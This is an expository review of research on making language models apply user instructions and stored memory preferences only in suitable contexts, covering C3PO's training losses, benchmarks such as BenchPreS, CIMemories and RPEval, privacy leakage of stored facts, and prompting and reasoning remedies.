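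S_overall gives equal weight to requests inside and outside the scope, but a real instruction may apply to only a small part of what a user asks for. If we put the scores into the earlier formula for the value per request, treating them as gains and losses of equal size, prompting is better than ignoring the instruction only when more than 43% of requests are in scope. For C3PO the threshold is 21%. Prompting is better than C3PO only when more than about 76% of requests are in scope, which might be true for a developer's formatting rule but is unlikely to be for a rule about emails to one manager.

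Stephan and colleagues report that C3PO follows instructions about as well as prompting does while reducing overgeneralisation by 30%, but this summary doesn't quite match their table. S_out falls from 0.503 with prompting to 0.150 with C3PO, a drop of 35 points on a 100-point scale, or 70% in relative terms. S_in also falls, by about a sixth.

### How C3PO works

C3PO turns one sentence into a set of training examples, some of which show the new behaviour and some the behaviour to keep.

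GPT-4 first lists categories of request that are slightly broader than the instruction's domain. For the Python instruction, these include data structures in various languages. It then writes in-scope and near-scope requests in each category. Near-scope requests are hard to write, so GPT-4 has to draft, check and revise them. In the example it receives, the instruction is to avoid the topic of Airbus quality. One draft is a request for a news story about an Airbus crash caused by a quality problem, and the revision changes the plane to a Boeing. The out-of-scope requests, which are unrelated to the instruction, come from the public collection. For each instruction, the researchers used 960 near-scope and 960 out-of-scope requests.

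Mistral then answers all of these requests without being given the instruction. For the in-scope requests only, it is then given the instruction and its original answer, and revises the answer to follow the instruction. Each in-scope request now has a better answer (the revision) and a worse one (the original). The other requests have only an original answer, which the model should keep giving.

The last step is training. Stephan and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights of a model alone and learns a small set of adjustments to add to them. The training minimises a sum of three terms:

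L = L_DPO(in-scope) + λ₁ · L_SFT(out-of-scope) + λ₂ · L_SFT(near-scope)

The DPO term teaches the new behaviour. For one in-scope request x with revised answer y⁺ and original answer y⁻, it is

L_DPO = −log σ( β · [ log(π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ] )

π₀(y|x) is the probability the model gave answer y before training, and π(y|x) is the probability it gives now. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and β, which the researchers set to 0.1, controls the strength of the training. Before training, both ratios are 1, so the bracket is zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the revised answer becomes more likely relative to the original.

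The DPO loss depends only on the probability of the revised answer relative to that of the original. Doubling the probability of the revised answer and halving that of the original gives the same loss as halving the revised answer's probability and cutting the original's to an eighth. DPO can therefore lower its loss while making both answers less likely, which fits the broken writing it produced when used alone. The DPO term also doesn't include any other requests.

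The two remaining terms protect the old behaviour. SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning, which means training a model to reproduce given answers. For a request x and the model's original answer y, the loss is

L_SFT = −log π(y|x)

If training makes an original answer half as likely, this penalty rises by 0.69, which has to be offset elsewhere in the loss. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the penalty counts, and both had to be above zero for the method to work well. The researchers set λ₁ to 0.2, though the results were not very sensitive to its value. Raising λ₂ above 0.1 sharply reduced adherence in scope and barely reduced overgeneralisation. Near-scope requests resemble in-scope ones, so training the model strongly to keep its old answers to the former presumably makes it more likely to keep them for the latter too.

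Stephan and colleagues also worked out what the DPO term would produce if training ran to its optimum. Write π₊ for the model when it revises an answer to follow the instruction, and π₋ for the model without it. The optimal trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to

( π₊ / π₋^(1−β) )^(1/β)

With β = 1 this is π₊, so the trained model would behave like the revising one. With β = 0.1 it is π₊ to the tenth power divided by π₋ to the ninth, which exaggerates the difference between them. Suppose the original model answers Python questions with bare code 40% of the time and the revising model does so 60% of the time (invented figures). The optimal model would then give bare code more than 99.9% of the time. One short round of training won't get that far, but it moves the model in that direction, and an exaggerated habit does more harm if it spreads to other requests.

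### Adding instructions together, and a stricter constraint

Users give more than one instruction, and retraining from scratch for each combination would be impractical. Because LoRA stores each instruction as a separate set of adjustments, the researchers tried adding two sets together, for ten pairs of instructions. The merged models followed both instructions about as well as separate models had followed one, and S_out did not change. This is encouraging, but a user collects far more than two instructions in a year, and the test does not show what happens with larger sets in which several instructions cover the same request. For example, the list of 100 includes being more concise in emails to a boss and being more casual in work emails to the team, and both instructions would apply to an email addressed to the boss and the team.

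Another experiment tested a stricter way of protecting the old behaviour. Standard C3PO trains the model to keep one of its original answers to each unrelated request likely. The stricter version, known as knowledge distillation, trained it to match the original model's probabilities for every possible next word at every point in the answer. Knowledge distillation has worked well in other research on keeping old skills while learning new ones, but here it substantially reduced how well the model followed the feedback on requests where it applied. Stephan and colleagues suggest that the model may need some freedom to change slightly on unrelated requests in order to change a lot on the relevant ones.

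### How far the results carry

GPT-4 was involved in almost every stage. It wrote half of the instructions, set the boundary between in-scope and near-scope requests, and judged most of the answers. If it set that boundary where a user wouldn't, the training and the test would contain the same error, and the scores would not reveal it.

The test also favoured C3PO over prompting. The training and test requests came from the same categories, with 80% used for training and validation and the rest for testing. C3PO was therefore trained on hundreds of examples of what GPT-4 considers near-scope, while the prompted model was given none. Context distillation with negative examples is a fairer comparison because it used the same protective data, and C3PO's lead over it in S_overall is 0.09 rather than 0.12. The researchers also chose their training settings using ten of the instructions they had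 written, which may have helped C3PO a little.

S_out measures only changes in the direction of the instruction. If a trained model wrote worse code or duller letters in general, neither score would necessarily show it.

A deeper limit is that C3PO assumes one sentence is enough to determine the scope. Every instruction in the study specifies a domain. If the instruction were just "no emojis", GPT-4 would have to guess whether a party invitation is in-scope or near-scope, and C3PO would then train that guess into the model's weights, where the user can't see or edit it.

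Even a stated domain can be vague. One instruction is to remember that the user lives in Alaska when answering questions about the weather, but a question about what to wear for a run tomorrow may or may not count. Another is to assume that the user means a golden retriever when she asks for pet health advice, and she may or may not want the same assumption for a question about dog food. Reasonable people could classify these requests differently, so any S_out score depends partly on where the researchers, or GPT-4, set the boundary.

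C3PO also requires thousands of generated requests and answers, followed by a training run, for each instruction. A company could justify that much work for a rule that applies to all its customers, but it would be hard to justify for one customer's emails to her boss.

### Later work on training from feedback

There seems to be no published replication of this test on a current model. Researchers have since done a good deal of work on training models from written feedback, but they have mostly tested whether models adopt the feedback, and much less often whether models apply it only where it was meant to apply.

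Preference data can be one-sided. In DPO, the same style of answer may repeatedly appear as the worse of two. *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis* (October 2026) argues that this may lead the model to rank that style lower even for requests where it would be suitable, because all requests share the model's parameters. It therefore adds reversed pairs, each using a related request for which the rejected answer would have been right. For the Python instruction, a reversed pair might use a beginner's request for a full explanation, where the bare code is the worse answer. In tests on held-out pairs, models trained this way still ranked answers correctly for the original requests and did much better on the reversed ones. C3PO uses its near-scope requests for a similar purpose, but it only shows the model the answer to keep and never marks the new style as wrong for those requests.

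*Configurable Preference Tuning with Rubric-Guided Synthetic Data* (2025) reverses which answer in a pair is preferred, depending on the system prompt. A model trained on such pairs should learn that neither style is bad in itself, but somebody still has to supply the right system prompt for each request. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) trains a model to produce answers that would receive a given piece of feedback. The feedback is still part of the input when people use the model, so, as with prompting, somebody has to decide which feedback belongs with which request.

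Context distillation has also changed since 2024. Stephan and colleagues tested an "off-policy" version, which trains the model on answers it wrote when given the instruction. When the model later works without the instruction, its partly written answer may look like none of those examples. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) instead has the model write answers without the instruction and trains it to match what a copy given the instruction would have written at each point.

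On-policy training has a weakness that matters for unusual instructions. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (Hao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested on-policy and off-policy training on maths problems that a model had failed in all of 128 attempts. Off-policy training improved the model substantially, while on-policy training barely helped. The model never wrote the beginning of a correct solution, so the copy could not show it how to continue. By the same logic, a model that never speaks like a pirate unprompted would be slow to learn to do so when discussing cars.

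Hao and colleagues combine the two approaches. They find the part of the model's answer that went wrong, have the copy rewrite only that part, and train on the rewritten words. On maths, coding and two interactive tasks, this beat the strongest alternative by 2.65% to 7.46%, with smaller changes to the model's weights. Smaller changes might also mean less overgeneralisation, but these tasks don't test for that, because a correction to a wrong proof is right for every user and the tasks include no similar requests on which the model's behaviour should stay the same.

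Other researchers have tried to learn from what users say in the normal course of a conversation. In the method of Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, the model goes back over its answer after seeing the user's next message. For each word (strictly, each token, which may be part of a word) it computes

A = log( probability given the user's message / probability without it )

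Training makes words with a negative A less likely and words with a positive A more likely. Suppose a user asks for a more formal version of an email, and the model gives "Hey" a probability of 0.30 without her message and 0.03 with it (invented figures). A is then about −2.3. When the next message was unrelated to the answer, such as a multiplication question after a draft email, A was close to zero and the model learned almost nothing from it.

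Kleine Buening and colleagues trained a model on interactions with a simulated user who liked short, casual summaries for beginners. A judge preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's more than 85% of the time after 50 interactions, and more than 95% of the time after 200. When the simulated user's preferences reversed after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted.

Kleine Buening and colleagues expect the request for a formal email to make the model more formal in future work emails. Their main experiments don't measure whether it also becomes more formal in messages to friends. They checked for general damage after training four models on 14,000 real conversations and found little, apart from a small drop for one model on hard maths and coding questions. Benchmarks of that kind don't show whether a model has started writing birthday invitations too formally. As with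 the models in CUPID, following the user's latest reaction works when a preference changes over time, but not when it depends on the recipient.

Training a model to respond better to feedback can make overgeneralisation worse. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026) uses reinforcement learning (training by reward) to make a model respond better to a teacher's hints about a problem. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) finds that a model trained to grade answers learns as much from an expert's written comments alone as from the comments, reasoning and scores together. Both results make written feedback more powerful. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, warns that models trained to respond to critiques may learn to follow them indiscriminately, even when they are wrong. Such models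 may likewise apply a critique that is correct in one domain to another where it is wrong.

*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents SLIFT, the closest successor to C3PO. SLIFT is designed to decide how widely each piece of feedback should apply. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) pursues the same aim without retraining, by storing corrections as rules with a stated scope. SLIFT splits a user's message into single points and sorts each one by comparing it with the original task. Let V be the set of answers that fully satisfy the task, and V_c the subset that also satisfies the user's point c.

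- If V_c = V, every valid answer already has to satisfy the point, as with the correction of a factual error. Li and colleagues label it Fix.
- If V_c is smaller than V but not empty, the point chooses between valid answers, as when a user asks for an analogy with cooking. They label it Spec.
- Points that are unclear, conflicting or about something else, such as a sudden request for a poem, become Null, and the model does not learn from them.

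Each of the two useful kinds trains its own LoRA adapter. The "Generalist" is trained on Fix points and changes the model's default behaviour. A term in its loss keeps it close to the original model, much as C3PO's protective terms do. The "Specialist" is trained on Spec points. Given a new task and the Generalist's draft, it either leaves the draft alone or writes guidance for a revision. Li and colleagues cite C3PO for the risk they want to avoid, which is that a refinement suited to one task gets applied to every task. They report strong results on MemoryBench and WildFB, two benchmarks for learning from user feedback.

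An email to a manager can be valid with an emoji in it, so SLIFT should label "no emojis" as Spec and keep it out of the default behaviour. That is more cautious than applying the instruction everywhere, but the Specialist still has to determine which future tasks the instruction suits, using only the task and the draft. A Specialist trained on messages from the two colleagues who both typed "keep it short" would have to treat them alike, unless the task contained a clue about who was asking.

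## Stored preferences in messages to other people

Most people's preferences reach a model through memory rather than training. In many products, this memory is just text placed before the conversation. Earlier systems stored notes about the user separately and retrieved the few that seemed relevant to each request. Once models could read much longer inputs, developers could skip the search and supply all the notes. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual result as a flat list of facts and preferences, all available to the model whatever the request is about.

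The wording around the list also matters. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar et al., 2025), a benchmark on memory and privacy, uses a copy of the template that OpenAI was using in September 2025. The template introduces the memories as knowledge from past conversations that "should be considered in how a response should be constructed", with no mention that some memories may suit only some responses. If a user once said that she likes jokes, that preference appears above every later request, along with a general instruction to consider it.

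Stored preferences are hard to apply to messages for other people. When a user who likes jokes asks why the sky is blue, she will read the answer herself, so her preference is a good guide to what she wants. When she asks for a letter to a court clerk, a tax officer or a lender, the reader never asked for jokes and may have power over her. She mostly wants the letter to have the intended effect on that reader, and her taste in chat is little help with that. If the assistant sends messages by itself, she may not see the draft.

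### How BenchPreS measures selectivity

*BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, March 2026) tests whether models handle this case well. Its 39 contexts each pair a recipient with a task, such as a bank loan officer with an application for a personal loan. Its ten fictional users each have about 152 attributes stored in memory. Five of these are preferences, and the rest are facts about the user, such as their background and finances. The preferences follow the options in ChatGPT's personality settings: a role for the model to play, a format, a tone, markers such as emojis or bold text, and a nickname.

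For each user and context, the model receives the whole memory in OpenAI's template and has to write only the message. Ten users, 39 contexts and five preferences give 1,950 cases to judge. Three people labelled whether each preference suited each context, and Yoon and colleagues kept only the cases on which all three agreed. A preference counted as suitable if reflecting it would be appropriate and help the message. For example, bold text is suitable in a letter to a tax officer, but a humorous tone isn't.

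Another model, DeepSeek-R1, then judged whether each message reflected each preference, not whether it should have. On a sample of 300 outputs, DeepSeek-R1 agreed with a human annotator 88.67% of the time.

Let g = 1 if a preference suits the context and g = 0 if it doesn't. Let z = 1 if the judge finds the preference in the message and z = 0 otherwise. The misapplication rate and the appropriate application rate are then

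MR = (number of cases with g = 0 and z = 1) / (number of cases with g = 0)

AAR = (number of cases with g = 1 and z = 1) / (number of cases with g = 1)

*Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (Jang, Jun and Lee, 2026) reuses the data and counts 1,287 cases with g = 0 and 663 with g = 1. A model with an MR of 40.95% therefore applies about 527 unsuitable preferences in one full run.

### What ten models did

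Yoon and colleagues had each model write three messages for every user and context, and averaged the results.

| Model | MR (lower is better) | AAR (higher is better) | AAR − MR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 40.95% | 87.33% | 46.38 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 52.99% | 87.93% | 34.94 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.15% | 87.63% | 26.48 |
| K-EXAONE 236B | 60.30% | 86.12% | 25.82 |
| Qwen3 32B | 68.22% | 81.45% | 13.23 |
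| gpt-oss-120b | 74.28% | 87.40% | 13.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 38.49% | 49.77% | 11.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58.04% | 68.78% | 10.74 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.48% | 88.69% | 2.21 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | 84.62% | 82.85% | −1.77 |

Gemini 3 Pro applied unsuitable preferences almost as often as suitable ones, so the recipient made hardly any difference. GPT-5.2 was the most selective model, but it still misapplied two preferences in five. Mistral 7B had the lowest MR only because it applied few preferences of any kind. All ten models could list every one of the user's preferences when asked, so Mistral 7B's low AAR didn't come from failing to find them in memory.

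One user liked humour, so the model titled a letter to a loan officer "Personal Loan Application: Turning a Plot Twist into a Comeback" and addressed it to a "Financial Wizard". Another user liked to be called "Rambo", and the model used that name to introduce him to his property insurance agent. The model may have misread this preference, since the user might want only his assistant to use the nickname. Nicknames and markers such as emojis had a high MR in all five models that the researchers compared by type of preference, but GPT-5.2 was much better at leaving out roles and formats.

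Yoon and colleagues conclude that models with a higher AAR consistently have a higher MR, as if models differed only in how strongly they apply preferences. The table supports this only weakly. Six models have an AAR between 86% and 89%, but their MRs range from 41% to 86%, so some models are clearly more selective than others. The correlation between the two rates is about 0.49 across all ten models and below 0.1 without Mistral 7B.

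Misapplied preferences did not always make a message less effective. A judge model scored how well each message achieved its task, from 1 to 5, with and without preferences in memory. Adding preferences lowered Gemini 3 Pro's average from 4.86 to 3.75 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's from 4.64 to 4.18. GPT-5.2's score barely changed, and DeepSeek V3.2's stayed at 4.73 even though it applied more than half of the unsuitable preferences. A real recipient, such as a loan officer, may judge a message more harshly than a model that checks only whether it achieves its task.

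### Reasoning and a selective prompt

Yoon and colleagues first tried reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers. They compared versions of Qwen3 235B and K-EXAONE with and without it. Reasoning raised both AAR and MR in both families, perhaps because it leads the model to treat each preference as a requirement.

Their second intervention added two sentences to the prompt, telling the model to include only preferences appropriate to the task and to suppress any that would violate its norms. MR fell in all four models for which they report full figures, and AAR fell only slightly. With this prompt, the reasoning version of Qwen3 235B became better than the non-reasoning version on both rates.

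The last two columns below use the earlier formula for value per request, p·AAR·g − (1 − p)·MR·l, with the same inputs (p = 0.3 and g = l = 1).

| Model | MR, default → selective prompt | AAR, default → selective prompt | Value, default | Value, selective prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.48% → 12.80% | 88.69% → 84.87% | −0.34 | +0.17 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 52.99% → 14.04% | 87.93% → 84.75% | −0.11 | +0.16 |
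| GPT-5.2 | 40.95% → 21.52% | 87.33% → 86.55% | −0.02 | +0.11 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.15% → 40.68% | 87.63% → 84.84% | −0.17 | −0.03 |

Gemini 3 Pro scores about −0.34 (0.266 − 0.605) with the default prompt and about +0.17 (0.255 − 0.090) with the selective prompt. All four models would do better with no preferences in memory when given the default prompt, but three of them make good use of the preferences when given the selective prompt.

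These weights are illustrative. A p of 0.3 is close to the mix in the benchmark, where 34% of cases call for the preference, but nobody has measured the mix in real letters. Equal weights probably understate the harm of a joke in a loan application. If wrongly applying a preference does more than about 2.8 times as much harm as rightly applying one does good, the value for Gemini 3 Pro is negative even with the selective prompt. For GPT-5.2 the limit is about 1.7 times.

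### How much a prompt can fix

Yoon and colleagues conclude that neither reasoning nor prompting fully resolves the problem, and they call for training that teaches models when to withhold a preference. Even with prompting, DeepSeek V3.2 still applied two in five unsuitable preferences. The average message in the benchmark has 3.3 unsuitable preferences, so an MR of 12.80% means about 0.42 mistakes per message, and up to two in five messages could contain at least one.

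However, the results do not show that these models cannot be selective. Adding two sentences removed 85% of Gemini 3 Pro's misapplications and lowered its AAR by less than four points. A model that couldn't tell which preferences suit a loan application would not have improved that much. The default template includes an instruction that the memories "be considered" but no hint that some may not fit, so Gemini's 86.48% may largely reflect a broad interpretation of an unclear prompt. Its remaining errors may also be fewer than they appear. The judge disagreed with the human annotator on 11.33% of the sampled outputs. If it wrongly found a preference that often in messages without one, even a perfectly selective model would have an MR of about 11%.

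The result is also more encouraging than the one Stephan and colleagues got with an older Mistral 7B, which kept over-applying instructions after being told to be selective. Yoon and colleagues don't report how their own Mistral 7B did with a selective prompt, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the tests.

Later work suggests that a weaker hint isn't enough. Jang and colleagues ran the BenchPreS cases on four newer open models, from the Ministral 3, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families. When asked only to decide which preferences applied, Gemma 4 31B rejected 99% of the unsuitable ones. The researchers then asked it to write the message and told it to consider which stored information was relevant. A judge scored how much the messages reflected the unsuitable preferences, from 1 (best) to 10, and Gemma averaged 9.44. More reasoning did not help gpt-oss-20b,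 which scored 8.04 at its lowest reasoning setting and 8.06 at its highest.

Splitting the job into two calls worked much better. Jang and colleagues had the model decide which preferences applied in the first call, then gave it those decisions in the second and asked for the message. Gemma's leakage score fell to 1.06, close to the minimum, and the model followed the suitable preferences about as well as before. The other three models' scores fell from 9.0–9.5 to 1.8–3.3. Making the decision and writing the message in a single response was less reliable, and Ministral 3 8B still scored 8.62 that way. A developer can therefore make some models far more selective without retraining them, but each message needs an extra call.

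There seem to be no published BenchPreS results for the leading models of autumn 2026. The nearest evidence is *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026), which tested Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and six other models on everyday requests. Each of its 1,227 test pairs keeps the preference and the request the same but changes the situation, so that the preference fits only one version. In one pair, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market stall. In the second version, the credit on her wristband covers only the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 chose the right reply to both versions from four options, but when it wrote its own reply to the second, it told her to skip the urn and have coffee at another shop later.

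The eight models used the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of the pairs that Lu and colleagues scored. A stricter prompt lowered GPT-6 Astra's figure from 71% to 54%, a smaller improvement than most in BenchPreS. The measure is strict in that it counts even implicit reliance on a preference as use. The researchers also excluded answers that offered one option for each situation without choosing between them, although some users might like them. Even so, the results give little reason to think that newer models no longer have the problem.

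### Letters with a clear right answer

Yoon and colleagues chose formal letters because people largely agree on what belongs in them. They started with 49 contexts and dropped ten, including a negotiation with an ex-partner over shared responsibilities, where the right tone depends on the relationship. They also removed the 5.7% of candidate preferences on which the annotators disagreed. The remaining errors are easy to recognise, but the error rates may not apply to messages to colleagues, neighbours or ex-partners. The selective prompt might also work less well there, since it relies on the model having learned the norms of the task.

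Many of the preferences are extreme. Few people want every answer in the style of a school newsletter or from the perspective of a comedian. A milder preference, such as one for short sentences, would do less harm in a letter to a lender, but it might also be harder for a model to determine whether it belonged there.

The labels depend only on the context and the preference, so they're the same for every user. The three annotators worked independently, but they were authors of the paper. The users are fictional, so nobody could ask them what they wanted. A comedian who has known his building manager for years may want the joke in his letter. If he does and the model leaves it out, the model has under-applied his preference, but the benchmark would count this as a success. BenchPreS measures what most people would find fitting, which may differ from the scope the user intended. The two probably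 match for a sarcastic letter to an immigration officer, and less often for a nickname.

A careful human assistant who was unsure would ask, or would send the draft with a note that she had left out the jokes. The benchmark doesn't allow either, because the model may output only the message. This restriction is realistic for an assistant that sends emails by itself, but less so for one whose user reads the draft first.

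BenchPreS counts a preference as applied whenever it is visible in the message, even if the model would have written that way anyway. Its two rates therefore partly reflect the model's default style, unlike the scores of Stephan and colleagues. If a model often uses bold text by default, for example, its AAR will partly reflect that.

### Facts the reader does not need

An unwanted disclosure can do the user more lasting harm than an embarrassing joke, because the reader can't unlearn a fact. CIMemories, from which BenchPreS took its contexts, draws on Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity to test how models handle stored facts about a user. Its ten fictional users each have about 147 attributes and 46 tasks. For an average task, about seven of the attributes are necessary to share and 84 are inappropriate.

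GPT-5 produced these labels by judging every attribute ten times as each of three personas from well-known privacy surveys (one distrustful of organisations, one pragmatic and one unconcerned). Mireshghallah and colleagues kept a label only if all the answers agreed, and left the remaining attributes out of the scores.

Completeness is the average share of necessary facts that a message includes, so it resembles AAR. The other measure, Violation@5, is much stricter than MR. The model writes five messages for each task. Of all the facts that the model should withhold in at least one task, Violation@5 is the share that appear in even one message where they don't belong.

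GPT-5 had a Violation@5 of 25.08% and a completeness of 56.61%. Qwen3 32B was slightly more complete (57.63%) but leaked 69.14% of the facts. Of the eight models, GPT-4o leaked the smallest share of facts (14.82%) but also included the smallest share of necessary ones (43.95%). One model-written message to a human resources department included the case number of the user's divorce, and another to an emergency room mentioned a withheld bonus of $3,500.

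These percentages are totals across many messages, not the share of a user's secrets that GPT-5 put into each letter. When it wrote one message per task, it had leaked 0.1% of the facts after one task and 9.6% after forty. Writing five messages per task raised the total to 25.1%, because different facts leaked on different attempts. An average fact is inappropriate in about 26 of a user's tasks, so at five messages per task it has about 130 chances to leak. If every chance were equal, a probability of about one in 450 per message would produce a 25% total. The risk from a single letter is therefore small, but it becomes large if a user lets an assistant handle her correspondence for years.

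Prompting worked less well here than in BenchPreS. Mireshghallah and colleagues tried three privacy prompts on GPT-5, and whenever violations fell, completeness fell too. One likely reason is that jokes are easy to separate from the content of a letter, while private facts are often mixed in with necessary ones. When writing to a financial aid office, GPT-5 covered the right topic but included too much detail, sharing 81.7% of the necessary financial facts and 14.3% of the unnecessary ones. Reasoning had a better effect than in BenchPreS. A reasoning version of Qwen3 30B leaked less than the ordinary version and was about as complete.

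GPT-5 labelled the data and was also one of the models tested, which may have favoured it. The judge counted a fact as revealed only if the message stated it in full, so it did not count hints. Hannoon and colleagues chose a different benchmark for their experiments because many of the memories in CIMemories depend on one another. This may make it hard to write a letter that explains a necessary fact without revealing a related one.

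Later training experiments on CIMemories have produced both better and worse results. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model to be more helpful can make it worse at telling necessary facts from inappropriate ones, so that it might, for example, mention an inheritance dispute in a visa application. *It Takes Two* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to judge disclosure by context. After 48 tasks, its Violation@5 was below 5%, compared with about 26% for the same model before training.

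## Stored preferences in unrelated requests

When a model writes to a loan officer, the recipient is a clue that the user's taste in jokes may not matter, but there is no such clue when the user asks for something for herself. Suppose a product has stored that she likes music with a strong rhythm, and she asks for audio to help her sleep. A model that suggests fast dance tracks has over-applied the preference, because what she enjoys while awake is a poor guide to what will help her fall asleep. The preference looks relevant because it is about music and she will be the listener.

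The example comes from *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026). The paper introduces RPEval, a benchmark that tests whether models identify when a stored preference is irrelevant to a request.

### Ignore, Support or Dominate

BenchPreS divided preferences into suitable and unsuitable ones. RPEval has three labels for a preference paired with a request:

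- Ignore means that the preference should not affect the answer, as when someone who likes the colour blue asks for a reading list.
- Support means that the preference can improve the answer but general suggestions are welcome too, as when someone who likes spicy food asks for a restaurant.
- Dominate means that the answer has to respect the preference, as when a vegetarian orders food.

GPT-4.1 wrote most of the data. It expanded 20 everyday situations, such as planning a family trip, into 100 and wrote about 800 short requests for them. Given a request and a label, it then invented preferences to fit both. Automatic checks cut about 15,000 pairs to 8,255.

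Two annotators labelled about 1,000 of these pairs without seeing GPT-4.1's label, and both agreed with it in 91.86% of cases. Where an annotator disagreed, the researchers showed them GPT-4.1's reasoning and kept the pair only if the annotator then accepted its label. This left a test set of 953 pairs: 691 labelled Ignore, 129 Support and 133 Dominate. This check could remove a pair but not correct its label. It removed fewer than 4% of the pairs, so it probably had little effect on the scores, though it did exclude the cases that people found most debatable.

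Feng and colleagues also classified the errors that models make when they write an answer. Three types come from treating a preference as more or less important than it is:

- In a filter bubble, the answer sticks to the preference although the user would have wanted general suggestions. A parent who values protein asked for vegetable dishes for a child who had started to like vegetables. GPT-4.1 suggested chicken rolls, a beef salad and a stir-fry with shrimp.
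- Redundant information mixes in suggestions that the user has no use for. Someone who likes elegant tableware asked what to pack for a camping trip with a dog, and the list included stylish pet bowls and a mini vase.
- Under-personalisation leaves out a preference that matters. Someone who dislikes films longer than two hours received three recommendations, all of them longer.

The other two types are low feasibility, where the suggestions are impractical, and verbose generation, where the answer keeps restating the preference. Filter bubbles and redundant information were very common in the models' answers, while under-personalisation was rare.

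### Do more capable models do worse?

In the simplest test, a model received one preference and one request, with instructions to decide whether and how to use the preference, and chose a label. In another test, the model wrote an answer and GPT-4.1 judged whether the answer handled the preference correctly. The last two columns give results from the writing test, with a prompt stating that some preferences may be inappropriate and can be ignored.

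| | Ignore (choosing) | Support (choosing) | Dominate (choosing) | Ignore (writing) | Dominate (writing) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.98 | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.04 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.84 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.66 |

The gap between people and models in choosing Ignore is large, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because the annotators worked from a detailed guide with examples for each label, which the models never received. A model that interpreted "Support" more broadly than the guide would lose marks even if it would have written a sensible answer. Most of the scores are multiples of 0.02, so each may be based on 50 requests, which would give it a standard error of up to about 0.07.

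Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences when they choose a label, but their table shows this pattern in only three of the four models. GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4.1, which did worse than DeepSeek-V3. Qwen2.5-7B is by far the smallest model, yet it has the lowest score. It seems to have answered "Support" to almost everything, which would explain both its 0.84 on that label and its low scores on the other two.

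The writing test looks better for the claim because the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, applied fewer preferences of every kind, much like Mistral 7B in BenchPreS. It ignored 38% of the irrelevant preferences, while the larger models ignored at most 8%, but it also followed only 66% of the preferences that should have dominated, while the others followed nearly all of them. None of the four models was noticeably selective. On BenchPreS's selectivity measure (AAR − MR), Qwen2.5-7B scores 0.66 − 0.62 = 0.04, GPT-5 scores 0.08, and the other two score 0.02 each. In any case, four models from three developers, which differ in much besides size, couldn't establish a trend.

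The prompts may partly explain these low scores. The plain prompt for writing tells the model to refer to the user's persona, and the version used in the table only adds that some preferences can be ignored. Yoon and colleagues got much better results in BenchPreS with a prompt that told models to suppress unsuitable preferences. In RPEval, models given a step-by-step prompt handled almost no irrelevant preferences correctly in their answers. But that prompt told them to analyse the user's preferences and finish with a personalised suggestion, so the result is weak evidence about whether reasoning helps.

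Choosing labels was harder when several preferences were in memory. People labelled 93% of the individual preferences correctly and got every label right for 73% of requests. The models labelled 39% to 56% of the preferences correctly and got every label right for at most 6% of requests.

### Using the way a request is phrased

Feng and colleagues propose a remedy, RP-Reasoner, that treats the wording of a request as evidence about what the user wants. It rests on the same rule we used to weigh the readings of "no emojis". For a possible intent i, a request q and a memory m,

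P(i | q, m) ∝ P(q | i, m) · P(i | m)

The last term is the prior, which here depends on the stored preferences. The term before it is the probability that someone with that intent would phrase the request this way. A user who wanted drums at bedtime would probably say so, since most people expect sleep music to be quiet. If she only asks for something to help her sleep, her silence about rhythm suggests that her usual taste doesn't apply. By contrast, a vegetarian who asks an assistant with a memory where to eat has less reason to mention her diet, because she expects the assistant to account for it.

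Models can't calculate these probabilities reliably, so RP-Reasoner uses rankings instead. One prompt has the model rank Ignore, Support and Dominate by how well the request expresses each intent without further information. Another has it rank them by how likely a user with this preference is to want or accept each one. The method adds each label's two ranks, picks the label with the lowest total, and breaks ties at random. The model then writes an answer using that label. Feng and colleagues estimate that this takes about twice as much compute as a step-by-step prompt.

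Adding ranks discards much of the information in the formula. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chances of this wording are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.02 under Ignore, Support and Dominate, and the priors are 0.35, 0.45 and 0.2. Multiplying and normalising gives Ignore a probability of 81%. But Ignore ranks first on wording and second on the prior, while Support ranks second and first, so their ranks both add up to three and the method chooses between them at random. The request can also affect both rankings, because the prompt for the prior includes it, although the prior is supposed to be independent of the request.

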